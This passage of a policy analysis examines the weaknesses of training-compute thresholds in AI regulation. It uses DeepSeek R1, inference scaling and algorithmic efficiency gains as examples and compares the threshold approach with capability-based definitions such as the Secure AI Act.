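The main complaint about compute thresholds is that a model's abilities increasingly depend on what happens after the initial training. Developers train the model further by rewarding correct answers to practice problems, and they let the finished model compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference, the computation a finished model does to answer questions. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists four ways to build a frontier-level model below the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones.

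The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. The second formula therefore gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then trained V3 further in reasoning and released the result, R1, in January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many mathematics and coding tests.

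Defenders of thresholds can point out that SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total, and that the EU's guidelines also count the computation used to generate artificial training data. This wouldn't have helped in R1's case, because by DeepSeek's account the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, against 2.8 million for V3, an increase of about 5%. The argument is stronger for developers that now use as much computing power for the later stages of training as for the first.

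Inference is harder to account for in a threshold based on training compute. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2023 that for some tasks a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. On that estimate, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could sometimes perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, which would be above the American reporting threshold. Someone has to pay for the extra compute on every answer, which limits how many people can use the model this way, but not a government or rich criminal group with one important question.

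A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about 27 months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that regulators have the power to revise thresholds quickly, using tests of what models can do to decide where to set them. But a lower threshold would cover many more companies, and one of the main reasons for choosing compute was that it affected only a few.

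*Beyond Training* still concludes that thresholds are useful as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. The EU has taken roughly this approach. A developer can argue that a model above 10^25 isn't dangerous, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is. This makes a mistake about utilisation less serious, provided officials have the staff to examine models above and below the threshold.

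A definition based on abilities, like the one in the Secure AI Act, would cover a model such as R1 if it scored high enough on the tests. It would also apply later, because officials can't run the tests until there is a model to test. A compute report can arrive before training begins, when the developer can still easily change its plans.
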